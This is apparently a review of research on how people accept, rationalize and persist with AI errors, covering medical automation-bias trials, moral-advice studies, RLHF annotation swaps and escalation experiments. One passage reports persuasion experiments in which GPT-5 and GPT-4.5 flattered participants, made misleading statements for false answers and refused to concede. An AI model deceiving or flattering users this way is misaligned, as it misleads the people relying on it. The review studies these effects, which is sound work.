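Many people now encounter AI errors while reviewing its output rather than asking it questions. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from documents. Participants who also had to correct wrong figures engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag them. Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did, and sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts.

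The effect of the extra work suggests that some people approve a figure they doubt because correcting it is a nuisance. An experiment that records only the final answer cannot distinguish them from people who believed it.

In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help and to estimate their own scores. Participants scored about 3 points higher than people who had taken the problems without AI in earlier research, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results.

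People overestimate themselves on many tests, so the AI may not have caused all of the overestimation here. The comparison with earlier test-takers is also weaker than a comparison between randomly assigned groups. But the usual pattern, in which the weakest performers overestimate themselves the most, disappeared when people used AI. Someone who thinks she got 17 out of 20 when she got 13 has little reason to recheck her answers and will be more surprised by a correction.

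### Doctors and wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known demonstration in medicine, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The suggestions did not actually come from an AI, and their error rate was much higher than that of systems in clinical use. The experiment showed that specialists can be misled in this way, but the size of the effect is a poor guide to what happens in today's clinics.

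*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a more recent trial with a real chatbot. The 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. One randomly chosen group saw suggestions with serious clinical errors planted in three of the six cases, and the other group saw suggestions without errors. About 70% of each group consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and those who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

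The trial had no group working without AI, so the difference in scores combines the effect of exposure to errors with the loss of the help that the other physicians received. Sánchez also notes that every participant had taken the course, so the trial shows that bad advice can still mislead trained physicians, but not whether the training helped.

Incorrect advice may mislead doctors simply because it is advice, whether or not it comes from an AI. Sánchez reports an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by about the same amount under either label. This is consistent with GPT-5's lead over human advisers in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because there the AI and the humans wrote their own arguments, and GPT-5's were longer and better informed.

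An AI can also mislead doctors by flagging nothing. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined the same images with and without AI prompts. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without the prompts to 39% with them. The researchers had deliberately filled the test set with errors. A reader who misses a cancer this way has not accepted a false statement, so they may have nothing specific to defend afterwards and may not remember having decided anything.

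The most informative medical experiment recorded each doctor's opinion before showing the AI's. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with links to its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and gave a final answer. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, and helpful changes of mind outnumbered harmful ones by almost five to one.

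Because the physicians answered first, the researchers could count commission errors in the strict sense. In the 48 cases where a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time and gave it up 35.4% of the time. By comparison, more than half of the puzzle solvers, by the estimate above, lost an answer they would otherwise have got right. The physicians, who were answering questions in their own field, were harder to mislead, though having already committed to an answer may also have helped them.

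Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought that none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought that at least one did. The researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so this difference doesn't show that such citations cause doctors to give in. Harder questions may lead to more plausible sources and also leave doctors less certain. Leaning towards the AI's answer may also have led physicians to judge its sources more generously. The researchers told them to judge the sources separately from the answer, but people can't always do that.

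### Evidence of weaker effects

Other studies have found professionals much less willing to accept an AI's wrong answers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed lung tissue with and without the help of an AI model trained on images. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the researchers counted 12 cases of harm from adopting its error, or one in ten of its errors. The rate must be higher among pathologists who would have been right without help, since only they could go from a correct diagnosis to a wrong one, but one in ten is still far below the 79.8% of wrong puzzle answers that people adopted.

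The pathologists were doing their own job and could check the model's diagnosis against the tissue in front of them. A person who doubts a chatbot's account of a physics problem often has no similar evidence to check. The errors also differed, because Shaw and Nave chose wrong answers that people already find tempting, while an image model's natural mistakes may look strange to an expert. This makes it hard to say how much of the difference in results came from expertise.

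Doctors sometimes ignore an AI that would have helped them. Sánchez describes a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians who had GPT-4 would have done much better if they had copied its answers, so most of them cannot have deferred to it automatically.

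The largest trial in a working hospital found no sign that doctors copied the AI's reports. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two Chinese hospitals to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to see the specialist directly. The chatbot took each patient's history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7% shorter for patients who used the chatbot. The researchers also used a text classifier to try to distinguish the notes of doctors who had seen a report from the notes of those who had not. It did little better than guessing, which they call "compelling evidence" that the 111 specialists were not directly adopting the chatbot's content.

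The trial does not fully support that claim. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the doctor's note in about two thirds of cases, and in most of the rest the doctor had left that part of the note blank. If the chatbot usually gives the diagnosis the doctor would have written anyway, copying it is hard to detect in the notes. The trial does show that a chatbot can become part of a busy clinic without visibly changing what doctors write down, but because the researchers planted no errors, it does not show what the specialists would have done with a wrong diagnosis.

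### Whether following the AI was reasonable

Participants in these experiments did not know that the researchers had rigged the advice. Someone who solves fewer than half of the puzzles alone and expects ChatGPT to solve nine in ten has good reason to take its answer. Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped slightly, since people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles and people without it solved 46%. Shaw and Nave write that surrender is not inherently irrational and that deferring to a statistically better system may be the best choice.

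Two details count against this defence. Checking the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle takes one addition, so trusting the chatbot saves little work. And in the third study, people who were earning money and could see the chatbot's mistakes as they went along still followed 58% of its wrong answers. If an adviser is right half the time and you are right 64% of the time on your own, you should prefer your own answer when you disagree. But participants had only a few puzzles to learn this from, and would have had no reason to suspect the chatbot early on.

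The students who gave up answers they were 95% sure of had some reason to do so. They had also felt very sure of their answers to the four earlier questions, which the researchers had chosen so that each student had got two right and two wrong. Students who received feedback therefore learned that they had been right on only half of those questions, while the model had been right on all four.

Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate how far students should have trusted the model on the fifth question, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the model's record. If the model had been right all four times, its chance of being right again is 5 in 6, or 83%. The student's own record of two out of four gives her no reason to favour her answer on a two-choice question, so she should switch to the model's. If the model had been wrong all four times, its chance of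 being right is 1 in 6, or 17%, and she should keep her own answer. Most students in the feedback groups did what the rule recommends, with 67% switching in the first case and 21% in the second. Switching to the reliable model's answer was sensible, but it lost those students a correct answer because the researchers had picked a question that the model got wrong.

Participants' increased certainty is harder to justify. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, average confidence on the last question rose from 21% before the conversation with the model to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%. Accuracy stayed near half by design, because the model always argued against the participant's answer and was right about half the time. But some participants had already seen the model get half or all of its earlier answers wrong, and a conversation averaging 1.2 minutes gave them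 little new reason to be certain.

So it was often reasonable to accept the AI's answer, and the experiments give little support to the idea that everyone who did so was careless. A person who made a reasonable decision that turned out to be wrong can later defend it truthfully by saying "it was usually right", without needing to invent a reason.

### Whether the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models that have since been surpassed, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the puzzle experiments, persuasion experiments and physician trial, the researchers arranged the errors themselves, so the results depend mainly on how people respond to a plausible wrong answer. There is no obvious reason why better models would change that response.

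People encounter fewer wrong answers as AI systems improve. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 questions in 100 and users accept 80% of its errors. They end up with 40 wrong answers. If a better AI is wrong on only 5 questions in 100, users end up with at most 5 wrong answers, even if they stop checking altogether. The high acceptance rates in these experiments suggest that users will often miss a good system's mistakes, but they don't imply that people using current systems hold many false beliefs.

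Newer models may also argue differently. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 flattered people in 8% of conversations and GPT-4.5 in 40%, on the same questions. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with changing someone's mind, so using less of it should have made GPT-5 less persuasive. But when arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made misleading statements more often (84% of conversations against 66%). It also never conceded in 702 conversations, while GPT-4.5 sometimes gave up a false position when a participant pushed back. Both models were following instructions to persuade, and they may behave quite differently when they give a wrong answer by mistake.

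Users change as well. Two thirds of the students who had feedback and a reliable model gave up a correct answer the first time the model was wrong. Someone who has checked their AI often enough to know it has been right for months resembles those students.

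## Experiments on reasons given after the choice

Most experiments on wrong AI answers record what people choose, and sometimes how sure they are, but not why they think they chose it. Only a few researchers have examined these reasons, which are hard to study because an experimenter usually cannot see what produced a choice.

In an early study, *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of computerised aircraft who flew test scenarios in which the automation could lead them into mistakes. When the pilots described how they had made their decisions, they were likely to "remember" signals they would have expected to see but that had never appeared. A pilot with such a memory sincerely believes he had a good reason to trust the automation.

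### Moral advice from ChatGPT

In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five people. Before answering, each person read advice that ChatGPT had written some months earlier, either for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some people saw ChatGPT's argument and others only its recommendation. Some were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser.

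| Supposed source of the advice | Did it include an argument? | Approved of pushing after advice to push | Approved of pushing after advice not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect on people's judgements, and neither the argument nor the source made a detectable difference to it.

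People then rated the plausibility of the advice and the moral authority of its source, each on a scale from 0 to 6. Among those whose judgement matched the advice, the version with an argument scored 4.31 for plausibility when it was attributed to ChatGPT and 3.79 when the same words were attributed to the moral adviser. The version without an argument scored 3.49 and 3.13, respectively. The moral adviser scored higher than ChatGPT for authority.

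Krügel and colleagues interpret this as rationalization. In their account, a moral dilemma is unpleasant, so people accept almost any advice that gets them out of it and then want to justify having done so. People who followed a moral adviser can cite the adviser's authority, but those who followed a chatbot have no such authority to cite, so they decide that the advice made good sense. As evidence, they note that adding an argument made ChatGPT's advice seem more plausible (3.95 against 3.29 among all participants) but did not make people more likely to follow it. If people had followed the advice because it seemed plausible, adding the argument should have led more of them to follow it.

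The experiment does not prove this, because the researchers did not vary people's need to justify themselves. Low expectations could produce the same ratings, since someone who expected nonsense from a chatbot in 2023 may have been surprised by a coherent paragraph and rated it generously. Krügel and colleagues reply that random assignment makes it unlikely that people followed ChatGPT because they found its advice more plausible. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the ChatGPT group had more people who were easy to please, but it cannot rule out that the name "ChatGPT" changed how people read the advice.

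The ratings from all participants, including those who went against the advice, complicate both explanations. Advice with an argument averaged 3.95 when it came from ChatGPT and 3.76 when it came from the moral adviser, a much smaller gap than among followers alone. According to the table, about 71% of people followed ChatGPT's version and 78% followed the moral adviser's. These figures imply that people who rejected ChatGPT's advice rated it at about 3.1, while people who rejected the moral adviser's rated it at about 3.7. Pleasant surprise should have raised ChatGPT's ratings among those who rejected its advice as well as those who followed it.

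Rationalization could explain the pattern if people who rejected ChatGPT's advice also justified their choice, by rating the advice as less plausible. But people may instead have deferred to a moral adviser even when the advice seemed weak, and followed a chatbot only when its advice seemed sound. Plausibility would then be a real reason for following ChatGPT. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the finding that adding an argument made the advice seem more plausible but did not lead more people to follow it.

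Some of the "followers" also had nothing to rationalize. Most people already think it wrong to push the stranger, so many of those who read advice against pushing would have given the same answer without it. Researchers could learn more by asking half the participants to rate the advice before making their own judgement. If Krügel and colleagues are right, ChatGPT's advantage should appear mainly among those who rate it afterwards.

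### Related experiments on advice and ratings

The finding that arguments add little has some support outside ethics. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among eleven products, saw an AI's recommended portfolio and then revised their own. The recommendation was either aggressive or cautious, and about 37% of the difference between the two carried over into participants' final portfolios. Adding a short rationale had no detectable effect on how far people followed the advice.

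Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, reached the opposite conclusion about moral advice. Their participants judged 18 dilemmas after hearing a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI. They report that people conformed more when the voice gave a reason of a sentence or two than when it gave only an answer. Their measure is hard to interpret because, as they describe it, participants conformed more when their answers were closer to those of a control group that heard no advice. One would expect people who conformed to the AI to end up further from the control group.

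Their interviews and written answers are easier to interpret. Another group heard actors posing as a unanimous human majority, and 56% of that group's spoken answers differed from what they wrote on a private form. Among those who heard an AI give reasons, only 2.6% of answers differed. So people who agreed aloud with the AI seem to have meant it. Some of them described the AI as a guide but insisted the decision was their own. One said, "I felt that the authorship was mine". That may be true, since someone who considers an argument and accepts it has made a decision.

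*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) found no sign that people gave advice higher ratings when it moved them further, as would be expected if they justify following advice by thinking better of it. In the study, 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and ranked them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to a person's circumstances and values, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. People who heard tailored arguments said the AI had influenced them more, but they did not rate it as detectably more correct or trustworthy. People who started furthest from the AI's ranking moved further towards it while rating its advice as less correct.

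These people changed their minds without exaggerating the merits of the advice, and they recognised its influence. Choosing between three reasonable stocks is less troubling than deciding whether to push a man off a bridge, so they may have had less to justify. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a slight rise in ratings.

People's own choices can affect their ratings even when no advice is involved. In the experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had asked to talk to an AI rated it as more empathic than did people who got an AI after asking for a human, although the AI's messages were about equally empathic in both cases. Those who asked for an AI may have been justifying their choice, or they may have liked AI more to begin with.

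If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people should readily name an AI's advice as a reason for their decisions. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), two of the researchers sorted the reasons people gave for their decisions after an AI agent had tried to persuade them. Most reasons were personal or practical, such as a habit of giving to charity. The share that mentioned the AI ranged from under a tenth to nearly half, depending on the scenario and the person's decision. Reasons that leave out the AI may still be accurate. For example, a regular donor who says she gave out of habit may well be right, even if the AI prompted her that day.

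### Defending a choice that someone has swapped

Choice blindness experiments avoid much of this uncertainty. Wu applied the method to annotation for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model on people's judgements of which outputs are better. Annotators typically read two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer.

Wu recruited 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of responses each, and asked them to justify about half of their choices on a separate page. For four of the pairs, that page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it. They could not see the other response or rely on a label such as A or B. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps.

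One pair of responses explained why Lucifer is called the "morning star". The participant chose the response that linked the name to the planet Venus, which shines in the morning sky, and to the Devil. The next page instead showed the rejected response, which said that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised the "specific and accurate information" about Lucifer being the brightest object after the moon and the sun. That claim appeared only in the rejected response, so it cannot be why the participant chose the other one.

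Wu points to the factual errors in the response the participant praised. The response is less wrong than it looks, because Lucifer was a Roman name for Venus as the morning star, and Venus is the brightest object in the night sky after the moon. But the response does not explain how the Devil came to have the name, and the participant had not chosen it moments earlier.

Most justifications were not like this one. Wu had language models sort them by which response they drew on, and then checked the results by hand:

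| What participants wrote after a swap | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Objected that this was not the response they had chosen | 18 | 9% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response they had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the response shown in its place | 42 | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

Only the 42 justifications that fitted the substituted response are good evidence of confabulation, sincerely giving a false account of why one chose something. In the 69 cases where the reasons fitted the original choice, people seem to have remembered why they chose it but not noticed, or not mentioned, that the text on the screen had changed. Vague praise could describe either response. So people let 91% of the swaps pass, but clearly invented a reason in only about a fifth of them.

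Even some of those people may have known that something was wrong. Eleven participants objected to at least one swap, and nine others never objected but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. The page also required a written answer of a minimum length, so a participant in a hurry could just describe whatever was on the screen.

The sample was small and all 18 detections came from 11 people, so the true rate is less certain than 200 swaps would suggest. Participants were also judging unfamiliar text, and nothing depended on which response they picked. Their choices matched the original annotators' only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, so many probably had no strong preference to remember. People notice more when they care about the subject, so a doctor asked to defend a diagnosis or an analyst asked about a figure in her own report would probably catch more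 swaps.

The experiment may apply more to people who quickly approve large amounts of AI output, because they too may remember little about each choice.

### What mistaken preferences do to a reward model

Wu also tested how much harm mistaken choices would do in training. During RLHF, developers use annotators' choices to train a reward model, which gives each response a score. The usual method turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer the first response:

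probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(first score − second score))

If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, their scores should differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If a random fifth of the recorded choices are reversed, A will appear to win 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. The gap will shrink by almost half, to ln(0.68/0.32), or about 0.75, but A will still score higher.

Wu found a similar pattern when training two small reward models on 160,800 pairs with some of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved when about a sixth of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about a third for the larger one. Accuracy, meaning how often the model scored the preferred response higher, hardly changed at first. For the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30%.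 A developer who checked only accuracy might not notice that anything was wrong.

A model trained on less reliable choices should be less certain, so a smaller gap isn't necessarily a fault. Wu did more damage by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest scores. The smaller model then reversed about 40% of its preferences, compared with 20% when the same number of errors were random. This matters because annotators are likely to be least sure of their choices when two responses are almost equally good.

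Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt. Reversing half the labels left them with no information, so the chosen response was inevitably no better than one picked at random. The model's scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer could mistake the failure for progress.

Wu's 91% figure does not measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong, because the swaps happened after participants had chosen, and companies that collect preferences do not secretly swap them. To find that number, researchers would need to know how often annotators choose differently when they see the same pair again, which Wu lists as future work.

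### Writers who prefer the AI's version of their opinion

Someone who lets an AI write for them may endorse a mistake about their own views. In the main study of *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs giving their opinions on political proposals. An AI then wrote its own version of each paragraph from the writer's numerical rating, bullet points or full text. The writers could edit the AI's version until it reflected their opinion, then said which of the two they preferred for explaining that opinion to someone.

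Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, usually very lightly, and preferred the AI's version 63% of the time. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than what they had written.

Other people then read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them. The AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale. The writers were on average uncomfortable with AI making them seem more extreme, rating their comfort at 35 out of 100, where 50 meant ambivalent. Röttger and colleagues also found that AI assistance made readers' impressions less accurate, judged against what the writers had reported about themselves.

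The writers may not have known about these changes, so the researchers tested warnings on a new group of 669. Some of them had to acknowledge a notice about what AI tends to do to people's writing, such as making their political opinions seem more extreme. They saw it before editing and again before choosing. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's version or preferred it. But the notice described only general tendencies, so writers still had to judge whether the AI had changed their own paragraph in these ways. Showing them how strangers had read both versions of their paragraph would have been a stronger test.

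A third experiment, with 769 writers, provides better evidence about the reason people gave. Röttger and colleagues had the AI produce several versions of a paragraph and used reward models to choose the one closest to the writer's position. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4. The share of people who preferred the AI's paragraph to their own fell from 58.9% to 48.8%, when it should have risen if they preferred AI text because it matched their opinions.

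The selected paragraphs also made writers seem less confident, clear and knowledgeable than the usual AI versions did. These qualities were probably a large part of what writers liked, and some writers probably mistook a well-argued paragraph for a faithful one. That would be a mild rationalization in the sense used here. But "It reflects my opinion better" can also mean "it explains my reasons better than I did", and readers found the AI paragraphs much more informative. A writer who meant that was giving her real reason, even if she overlooked what else had changed.

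### Reasons learned from the AI

People can also give a bad reason because the AI supplied it. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, a task most of them knew little about. One group worked alone, while the other three saw an AI's answer, which was always correct. Of those three, one got no explanation, one got a correct explanation, and one got an explanation that described features of the wrong style. After twelve buildings, all participants classified six more without the AI and then described each style in their own words.

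| Help received earlier | Later accuracy without the AI | Quality of their descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer only | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer with a correct explanation | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer with a wrong explanation | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had seen wrong explanations gave worse descriptions than people who had seen only the answers, but not reliably worse ones than people who had worked alone or had seen correct explanations. They were also not significantly less accurate than any other group at classifying buildings. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impair both reasoning and the ability to do the task, but only the claim about reasoning has much support, and it rests on one comparison between two groups of 40. They tested only for harm, and the difference would have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance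 if the test had also allowed for a benefit.

If the effect is real, it makes rationalization harder to identify. Someone who says that a building is Art Deco because of its curving floral ironwork, which is typical of Art Nouveau, may be inventing a reason for an answer she copied, or she may be repeating an explanation from the AI that convinced her. In the second case, correcting her answer would not be enough, because she would still take floral ironwork as a sign of Art Deco on the next building.

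## Experiments on persisting, quitting and blaming once an error is known

Few people in the experiments on reasons knew they had made a mistake when they explained themselves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people decide what to do once they do know, mostly using imaginary companies rather than AI. In some experiments people stuck with failures, and in others they gave up on a good adviser after seeing it make a mistake.

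### Staw's investment experiment

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, Staw (1976) asked business students to play an executive at a struggling company. Its consumer products and industrial products divisions had both slid from healthy earnings to small losses over ten years. The students read the figures, gave an extra $10 million for research and development to one division, and wrote a short explanation of their choice.

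They then read what had happened over the next five years. Half read that the division they had funded had returned to profit while the other lost more money, and the rest read the reverse. They all now had another $20 million to split between the divisions however they liked. A separate group of students skipped the first decision and read that somebody else had made it.

In the experiment, according to *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993), students who had made the first choice and learned that it had gone badly put 64.8% of the new money into the same division, compared with 46.0% among those who learned that it had gone well. The difference was smaller among students who had inherited the first choice.

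Staw's explanation, drawn from dissonance theory, was self-justification. People who are responsible for a failure want to show that their decision was sound, and investing more might still prove them right.

Prospect theory predicts much the same behaviour without assuming that people want to justify themselves. It holds that people take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Many people who would take a certain $500 over a coin toss for $1,000 will choose a coin toss that might cost them $1,000 over a certain loss of $500. An executive who regards the first $10 million as her own loss may gamble to win it back, while her successor, who has lost nothing, has less reason to.

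In 2009 Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues proposed an even simpler explanation. People who choose a division presumably think it is the better one, and a few bad years may not change their minds. People who inherit the decision agree with it only some of the time. Suppose that, after bad news, everyone puts 60% of the new money into the division they liked better at the start. Those who made the first choice will put 60% into the failing division. If half of the successors would have chosen the other one, the successors will put in (60 + 40) / 2 = 50% on average. That produces a ten-point gap without anyone trying to justify an earlier choice. Chen and Risen found a similar flaw in the experiments on choosing between products. But this explanation can't account for the other half of Staw's result, in which people put in more money after bad news than after good news.

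The students' task also had no right answer. After five years, the failing division was losing about $4 million a year on sales of $783 million, and the other was earning about $1 million on sales of $910 million. The students could not tell from these figures what another dollar would earn in either division, and the failing one might have needed the money more. Staw showed that bad news changed how students divided the money, but not that they divided it badly.

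### Attempts to repeat the result

Armstrong and colleagues obtained Staw's original materials and changed the subject from research to advertising or product design. All 365 students made the first choice themselves, because Staw had found the strongest effect among people who did. Some students saw yearly results and others saw the same figures labelled as quarterly, to test whether people persisted only because they thought the investment needed more time.

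| Investment and type of results | Number of students | Share reinvested after bad results | Share reinvested after good results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staw's original: research, yearly | 119 | 64.8% | 46.0% |
| Advertising, yearly | 79 | 57.8% | 58.8% |
| Advertising, yearly | 26 | 55.5% | 64.8% |
| Advertising, quarterly | 28 | 64.3% | 53.6% |
| Advertising, yearly | 56 | 49.8% | 50.4% |
| Advertising, quarterly | 49 | 58.1% | 54.2% |
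| Product design, yearly | 59 | 45.8% | 48.5% |
| Product design, quarterly | 68 | 47.5% | 56.3% |
| Average of the seven new comparisons | | 54.1% | 55.2% |

Only the two quarterly advertising comparisons differed in the same direction as Staw's result, and both differences could easily be due to chance. Several of the groups were too small to detect a modest effect, but a gap like Staw's 19 points would have shown up in the average. The students' reasons also seemed sensible to the researchers. Many wanted to spread the money because they were unsure, or to avoid an abrupt change until they knew more.

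These experiments could not test the effect of responsibility, because no participant took over a decision someone else had made. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave a Polish translation of Staw's scenario to people who had either made the first choice or read that someone else had made it. They analysed 365 people and found no escalation. Participants put more money into whichever division looked more promising.

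They had left out the step in which people explain their first choice in writing. People who never argue for an investment may find it easier to drop, since in the large experiment on tuition fees, students' opinions changed when they wrote arguments, whether or not they had felt free to refuse. But Armstrong and colleagues kept the written explanation and still found little sign of escalation.

Other recent results are more favourable to Staw. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, re-examined the question using experimental economics. People in their experiment reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and when they had been responsible for the investment. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports "partial support" for Staw's findings. Responsibility probably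 matters in some situations, but the effect is too unreliable to predict how a particular accountant or programmer will react to bad news.

Experiments in which one option is plainly better give clearer evidence that some people persist for bad reasons. In Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell's *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (2020), people worked to earn a lottery and could then swap it for one that was better in every respect. Most switched, but 23% kept the worse lottery. People's general tendency to overvalue things they already own explained only about a third of this.

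*Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found that people also persisted more with a task after a partner had put effort into it. A programmer might therefore hesitate to delete 2,000 lines of code that she did not write, but if an AI produced the code in two minutes, it may not feel like anyone's hard work.

### How people use new information and advice

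Many researchers believed that people responsible for a failure look mainly for good news about it before they decide what to do next. This belief rested largely on one study from 1987. Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, repeated that study with more participants and then improved on its methods. They found that people responsible for the failure searched no more selectively than people who had inherited it.

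The bias appeared when people evaluated the information they had found. Those who had made the original decision gave more favourable ratings to information that supported investing further, and this accounted for part of their extra investment. If AI users behave the same way, someone who looks into a disputed answer may read both sides and still come away reassured, and a record of the pages they opened would not show the bias.

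*The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) reports three experiments in which people with a failing project received advice from experts. They invested more when the experts recommended continuing and less when the experts recommended stopping. Warning them that the experts might be biased weakened this effect, but even people who knew for certain that the experts were trying to manipulate them could not ignore the advice completely.

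This matters for AI because a user whose project runs into trouble can ask the chatbot that suggested it whether to carry on. If the chatbot tends to encourage people, knowing this may only partly protect her. By the same reasoning, a chatbot that recommends stopping could save her a good deal of money. The experiments did not test either case, and people may respond differently to an adviser that has just failed them than to a new expert.

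### Trust in people who persist

Other people may reward persistence, which would give someone a reason to continue a project even when it is no longer worth finishing. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) tested this in *Staying the Course*. They recruited 3,888 people across three experiments and analysed answers from 2,620. In the first experiment, people read about a chief executive who had completed 90% of the work on a product when a competitor launched a better one. Some read that the executive finished the product anyway, and others read that the executive abandoned it to limit the company's losses.

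Readers rated the executive who carried on about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both integrity and goodwill towards others. Their ratings of that executive's competence were not reliably higher, so they seem to have admired the loyalty more than the judgement.

In the second experiment, each participant could pass any share of a small sum to another player, who had supposedly made the executive's decision. The experimenters would triple the amount passed, and the other player could return some of it. Participants sent 60% of their money to a player who had carried on and 47% to one who had stopped.

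In the third experiment, participants made the executive's decision themselves and then chose how much money to return. Those who carried on returned 35%, against 31% for those who stopped, so the extra trust had some basis. Participants were about equally likely to carry on whether or not they thought the other player would see their decision. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed how others would judge them, but the result is also consistent with reputation having little to do with their decisions. The researchers excluded more than four in ten recruits from this experiment for failing comprehension questions.

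The reward for persistence is more likely to encourage someone to continue a project begun on an AI's advice than to defend a false claim. An executive who finishes a product is keeping a commitment, even if it is an expensive one, but an analyst who insists that a made-up statistic is real is not, and a colleague who looks it up will probably trust her less.

### What is known about AI users

No published experiments seem to have tested escalation directly in people who use AI. Such an experiment would study people who keep prompting a chatbot after it has failed, build a program around faulty AI-written code, or put more money into a project that an AI recommended. It would compare them with people who inherited the same situation from someone else.

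The closest evidence comes from experiments by Shaw and Nave and by Jones and colleagues, in which many participants kept following an AI's advice even after learning of its mistakes. But each question was new, so participants had no earlier answer to defend.

Researchers have also given language models investment tasks like Staw's. The models mostly cut their losses when deciding alone, but almost always escalated their commitment when several deliberated as equals.

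Repeated prompting shows why an experiment would need the comparison with people who inherit the problem. Suppose a programmer needs a function that would take her 60 minutes to write by hand, and each prompt takes five minutes, including testing the result. Another prompt is worth trying if its chance of success, multiplied by the 60 minutes it would save, is more than five minutes, so the chance has to be above 1 in 12.

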